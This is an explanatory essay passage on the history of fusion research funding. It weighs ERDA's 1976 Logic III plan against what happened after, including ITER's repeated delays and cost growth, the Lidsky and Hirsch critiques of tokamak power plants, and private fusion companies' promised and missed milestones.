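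In July 1977 Europhysics News reported that opponents of very large tokamaks expected the main physics questions (confinement, heating, the pressure limit and impurities) to "barely be answered by 1985". They were about right, since H-mode, Troyon's pressure limit and Goldston's formula all date from the first half of the 1980s. These results came too late for the successor to TFTR that would have been chosen in 1979 under Logic III.

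Supporters of large tokamaks argued that reactors would have to be large anyway, so researchers should tackle the physics and technology of large systems as soon as possible. This is a good argument for spending more, because only experiments could reveal the loss of confinement, and a better-funded programme could have installed powerful beams on more machines sooner. It might have found the problem around 1980 and built a corrected machine within the following decade. ERDA had allowed for such a setback with a later Logic III date of 2005. Full funding would probably have produced a burning plasma decades before ITER will, but the plant planned for 1998 also depended on the physics going well, which it did not.

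The cancellation of Livermore's large mirror machine, which had cost close to 400 million dollars, is a less clear case. Conn says it was cancelled because the budget could not pay for running it alongside TFTR and because results from smaller mirror machines had fallen below expectations. More money would have removed only the first reason.

### What the rest of the world spent

Other countries besides the United States could have built a fusion plant. Conn puts world spending on fusion at more than a billion dollars a year by 1980, and Potter puts it at nearly 1.3 billion in the early 1980s, when there were almost 300 fusion devices besides the three largest, 70 of them tokamaks. Adjusted for inflation in the same way as the American budgets, this was between 800 million and a billion dollars a year in 1978 money. Logic III required 528 million in 1980 and 648 million in 1984, so for a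 few years the world was spending more than ERDA had asked for.

Congress provided about $4.5 billion (in 1978 dollars) from 1978 to 1998, which also allows a rough estimate of world spending over the whole period. ERDA put the American share of world effort at about a third in 1976, and the figures for the early 1980s imply about the same. If the share stayed at a third, the world spent about $13.5 billion. If it averaged a quarter, which is plausible given the later American cuts, the total was $18 billion. Logic III's $15.5 billion lies between the two, but in 1998 no country had a demonstration plant or a magnetic machine past breakeven.

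This comparison weakens the funding argument but does not defeat it, because Logic III was one programme in which each machine prepared for the next, while world spending went to several programmes that did similar things at the same time. TFTR, JET and JT-60 were all machines of the same generation, and afterwards none of their sponsors paid for a next-generation machine alone. The Soviet Union planned its own breakeven tokamak, T-20, but never built it. The totals also mix currencies and wage levels, and they may include some laser research. The funding argument therefore holds in a narrower form. The world had enough money for fusion research, but nobody put enough of it into a single larger machine until governments eventually did so with ITER.

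### ITER's dates and costs

By 1998 the ITER partners had a design for a tokamak that would ignite and produce 1,500 megawatts of fusion power. They expected it to cost about 10 billion dollars and to start in 2008. The United States left the project in 1998, and the others halved the expected cost by accepting a smaller machine with 500 megawatts and a gain of 10. In 2006 seven members, including the United States, which had rejoined, signed an agreement to build it.

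| Year of plan | Planned start | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2008 | 10 |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019, later 2020 | 9 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

Every plan for ITER since 1998 has put its start nine or ten years away. Between 1998 and 2024, the planned start moved from 2008 to 2034, which is almost 50 years after the project was conceived in 1985, according to Physics World.

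The last step in the table exaggerates the latest delay, because the two plans define the start differently. The plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test in hydrogen at 100,000 amperes, in a machine without its divertor. In Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, calls it "really rather symbolic". In 2034 the machine is to have most of its components, and 27 months of research will follow. In *The implications of the new ITER schedule* (2024), Sibylle Günter, director of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, also warns against comparing the two dates. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), operation at full magnetic energy moved from 2033 to 2036 and the start of D-T operation from 2035 to 2039. By these milestones, ITER lost three or four years in the eight years between the plans.

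ITER's costs are hard to trace because members contribute mostly components, and *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* explains that most governments do not have to publish what these cost. TechSpot gives an early price of around 5 billion dollars for a machine that would start in 2020, and a recent price of over 22 billion, to which the 2024 plan adds about 5 billion. According to Research Professional News (2018), construction costs were by then 82 per cent above the 2010 estimate.

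European figures suggest a higher total. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors now puts Europe's contribution at 25.8 billion euros, up 4.2 billion. Europe pays for about 45 per cent of construction, according to Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. If the other members' shares were proportionally as expensive, the whole project would cost about 57 billion euros. That is an upper estimate, since the same component may be much cheaper to make in China or India, and the European figure may cover more than construction.

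### Why ITER is late

Politics delayed ITER most at the beginning. Eight years passed between the 1998 design and the agreement to build, while the partners looked for a cheaper machine and then argued over whether to put it in France or Japan. More willingness to pay would have shortened this delay, which supports the funding argument. The members also divided the manufacturing among themselves so that each country's industry could learn from it. Europe and South Korea, for example, both made sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the plasma. Europe finished its last one only in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Political ties have lasted, however, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still takes part despite European sanctions.

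Management problems account for part of the later delay. In April 2016 the European Parliament's budgetary control committee voted unanimously against approving the accounts for ITER's budget, according to EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016). In its report, the committee complained of cost overruns, delays and mismanagement. Two months later the project adopted the schedule with a first plasma in December 2025, which its council called "challenging but technically achievable", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. By October 2020 ITER had said publicly that it could not meet that date. In 2024 it admitted that some of its planning had been too optimistic, and that its "project culture", design and manufacture had all had quality problems.

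Manufacturing caused the most visible trouble at ITER. Some key components needed repairs, and the Covid pandemic closed factories and delayed shipping and inspections. A presentation by ITER's Alain Becoulet lists the problems as late deliveries (for example, of the vacuum vessel), poor quality, the nuclear regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the recent rise in cost to component defects, inflation and supply chain problems.

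Plasma physics is on neither of ITER's lists, since the machine has not yet held a plasma, but it is the reason the project is so expensive. A tokamak with ordinary superconducting magnets has to be very large to hold its heat for several seconds, and ITER has nearly ten times the volume and weight of any existing one. The new plan also spends time and money on physics problems that the old one had left for later. It includes more heating, more tests of the system that protects the machine from disruptions, and a tungsten wall instead of beryllium, which a power plant would be unlikely to use.

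The project has kept to its schedule since 2024. ITER (2025) reported that work in 2024 and 2025 was somewhat ahead of schedule and below the planned cost, and ITER (2026) again reported strong progress in June. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth of the tokamak's nine modules was in place almost six months early. On 25 and 26 November the crew lowered the seventh, a load of about 1,400 tonnes, into a gap with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side. The last two are due in spring 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The crew must then weld the sections into one sealed chamber.

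ITER is good evidence that funding a large machine does not ensure that it is finished on time. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened under Logic III, because a single national programme would have avoided the long negotiations and much of the division of labour. But it casts doubt on ERDA's cost estimates. ERDA allowed 1.2 billion dollars to build a demonstration plant, or about 6 billion in today's money. That is about a quarter of the lower cost estimates for ITER, which will generate no electricity.

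### Whether anyone would buy a tokamak

Two critics with long experience in fusion thought that even a successful tokamak would fail as a power plant. One was Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on fusion for about twenty years. In 1983 he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in the institute's magazine, *Technology Review*. He accepted that physicists might well make D-T fusion work, but wrote, "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey 1999) quotes his main arguments and answers them.

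Lidsky's case starts from the 14 MeV neutrons, which a thick blanket and a shield must stop before they reach the magnets. He put the distance from the centre of the plasma to the outside of the magnets at about 5 metres. Such a machine produces much less power per cubic metre than a fission reactor, and all its power has to cross one inner wall, while a fission reactor spreads its heat over thousands of thin fuel rods. The neutrons also weaken the wall and make it radioactive, so workers would have to replace parts of a large, complicated machine by remote control. This takes time, and a plant that is often shut down produces expensive electricity.

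Stacey cites a design for a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, with a ring 5.6 metres in radius and a wall 1.4 metres from the centre of the plasma. If its cross-section were round, the wall would have an area of about 310 square metres. The plant needs about 2,500 megawatts of heat, and about 2,000 would cross the wall as neutrons, a load of about 6.5 megawatts per square metre. A taller plasma would have a larger wall, so the load would be somewhat lower.

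Stacey, a nuclear engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replied that Lidsky had overestimated the size needed and that engineers could solve more of the problems than he allowed. Better-controlled plasmas could be smaller, which would reduce the 5 metres to 3 or 4. With ordinary stainless steel, workers would have to replace the innermost few centimetres about once a year, but components more than half a metre behind the wall would last for the life of the plant. New steels and vanadium alloys could make replacement less frequent. He compared the complexity of a fusion plant to that of a jet airliner, which works reliably because of careful engineering.

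Although Stacey defended tokamaks, he expected their electricity in the middle of this century to cost about 25 per cent more than electricity from coal, 50 per cent more than from advanced fission plants and twice as much as from gas. He thought that further progress, a charge for carbon dioxide, or credit for producing less troublesome waste could narrow the gap.

Lidsky wanted researchers to switch to fuels that release few or no neutrons, such as hydrogen with boron. This would remove his main objection but make the physics much harder. According to Stacey, any fuel other than deuterium-tritium gives 50 to 100 times less power at the same pressure and needs 25 to 50 times better confinement.

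The other critic was Robert Hirsch, who had started the work on the 1976 plan. By 1985 he was at the oil company Arco, and in *Whither fusion research* he called for a dramatic change of course. He argued that a useful reactor must produce power at a competitive price, work reliably, be quick and cheap to maintain, and be safe and clean. He did not think tokamaks could do this, and suggested two other ring-shaped designs, the reversed-field pinch and the spheromak, which need much weaker external magnets. But by Stacey's figures, the reversed-field pinch was still short of the confinement a reactor needs by a factor of about 100,000 in 1999, while the tokamak was within a factor of 20. That year, in Hirsch, Kulcinski and Shanny (1999), *Fall 1999 Update*, Hirsch joined Lidsky in favouring fuels that produce few or no neutrons.

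Hirsch set out his case against the tokamak more fully in *Fusion Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He used criteria that the American electricity companies' research institute had drawn up in 1994. Because a new technology is risky, these companies wanted fusion plants to be cheaper over their lifetime than proven alternatives. Also in 1994, engineers at Livermore calculated that the core of ITER, in the larger design of the time, had over 60 times the mass of a comparable fission reactor's core. Hirsch took mass as a rough guide to cost.

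This comparison doesn't settle how much a whole fusion plant would cost, because turbines, generators and buildings cost about the same for both kinds of plant. If the core made up a tenth of the cost of a fission plant and a tokamak's core cost 60 times as much, the tokamak plant would cost about seven times as much. Detailed design studies, such as those Stacey used, give a much smaller difference, but they assume materials and plasmas that nobody has yet tested in a working plant.

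Hirsch also expected regulators to demand a huge containment building, because superconducting magnets sometimes lose their superconductivity suddenly and release their energy. ITER's magnets will store about 40 gigajoules, equal to roughly ten tonnes of TNT. This argument is now somewhat weaker in the United States, where regulators have decided not to regulate fusion plants under the same framework as fission reactors. Paz-Soldan thinks this decision could affect the cost of fusion power more than any advance in physics.

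The two critics' arguments weaken the claim that more money would have brought fusion power into ordinary use, since a demonstration plant in 1998 would have competed with cheap gas and coal. They do not bear directly on ERDA's dates, which were for a demonstration plant that a government could build whatever its electricity cost. They also weaken Conn's view that only outside events caused the cuts. Hirsch and Lidsky were both advisers on the fusion report of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology. The National Academies' review *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* had already pointed out that engineering, environmental effects and cost were untested. When Congress cut the fusion budget for 1985, it also asked for a new plan, according to the *Summary of the Fusion Power Associates' Symposium*. How much the critics influenced these decisions is unclear, but Congress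 had heard reasons to doubt fusion as well as reasons to postpone it.

### What private money has bought

Private investors have also put large sums into fusion since about 2020. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced in July that it had raised another billion dollars, for a total of 4 billion. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), the company says that its 4 billion is about 30 per cent of all the capital the fusion industry has raised, which implies an industry total of roughly 13 billion. A chart that Paz-Soldan reproduces shows about 1 billion by 2020 and 7 billion by 2024, so the total has nearly doubled in two years. The industry total is still only about a sixth of the cost of Logic III in today's money.

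The companies' promises have been more specific than most earlier forecasts, and some of the dates have already passed.

| Company | Event promised | Promise made | Date promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Test of a full-size magnet for SPARC | 2018 | 2021 | Met |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | SPARC past breakeven | 2021 | 2025 | Slipped to 2027 |
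| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | ARC plant supplying the grid | 2024 | Early 2030s | Open |
| Helion | Net electricity from its Polaris machine | 2021 | 2024 | Missed |
| Helion | Electricity for Microsoft | 2023 | 2028 | Open |
| General Fusion | Demonstration machine at Culham | 2021 | 2025 | Missed |

Of the companies' tokamaks, SPARC is the closest to breakeven, and its two-year delay is small by fusion's standards. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as saying that the machine is "about 80% complete". The company, founded in 2018, has taken eight years to get this far. It predicts 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power and a gain above 10. In 2021 it expected to reach breakeven in four years, and it now expects to do so in about one, while ITER's start is still as many years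 away as it was then.

SPARC is the best evidence that concentrated money speeds up fusion research, but money is not the only reason for its progress. Its magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered only in 1986. Manufacturers could not supply large amounts of suitable tape until decades later, so no budget in the 1976 plan could have bought such magnets. SPARC's designers could also draw on decades of results from publicly funded tokamaks. If SPARC succeeds, it will show that a well-funded group can build a breakeven tokamak quickly now, but not that ERDA could have done so in the 1980s.

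John Holdren chaired the 1989 committee whose cautious forecast has held up so far. He thinks too much early money could even slow fusion down. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), he warns that investors who expect quick returns may commit the field to designs that lead nowhere. He thinks the problems that remain after breakeven, such as neutron damage and tritium handling, are not much easier than reaching breakeven, and he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

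Mumgaard, by contrast, promises commercial fusion on the grid in the 2030s. His company plans a plant in Virginia, called ARC, that would supply about 400 megawatts. Potter expects at least one private company to build a working reactor, but sees the price of its electricity as the harder test. Paz-Soldan says pilot plants are about a decade away, but that this is not a promise and depends on continued investment. Governments have become more careful about dates. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a fusion strategy that aims to have the rules, industry and finance in place by 2034 for companies to build the first commercial plants. Feore points out that the 2034 deadline is not a target for generating electricity.
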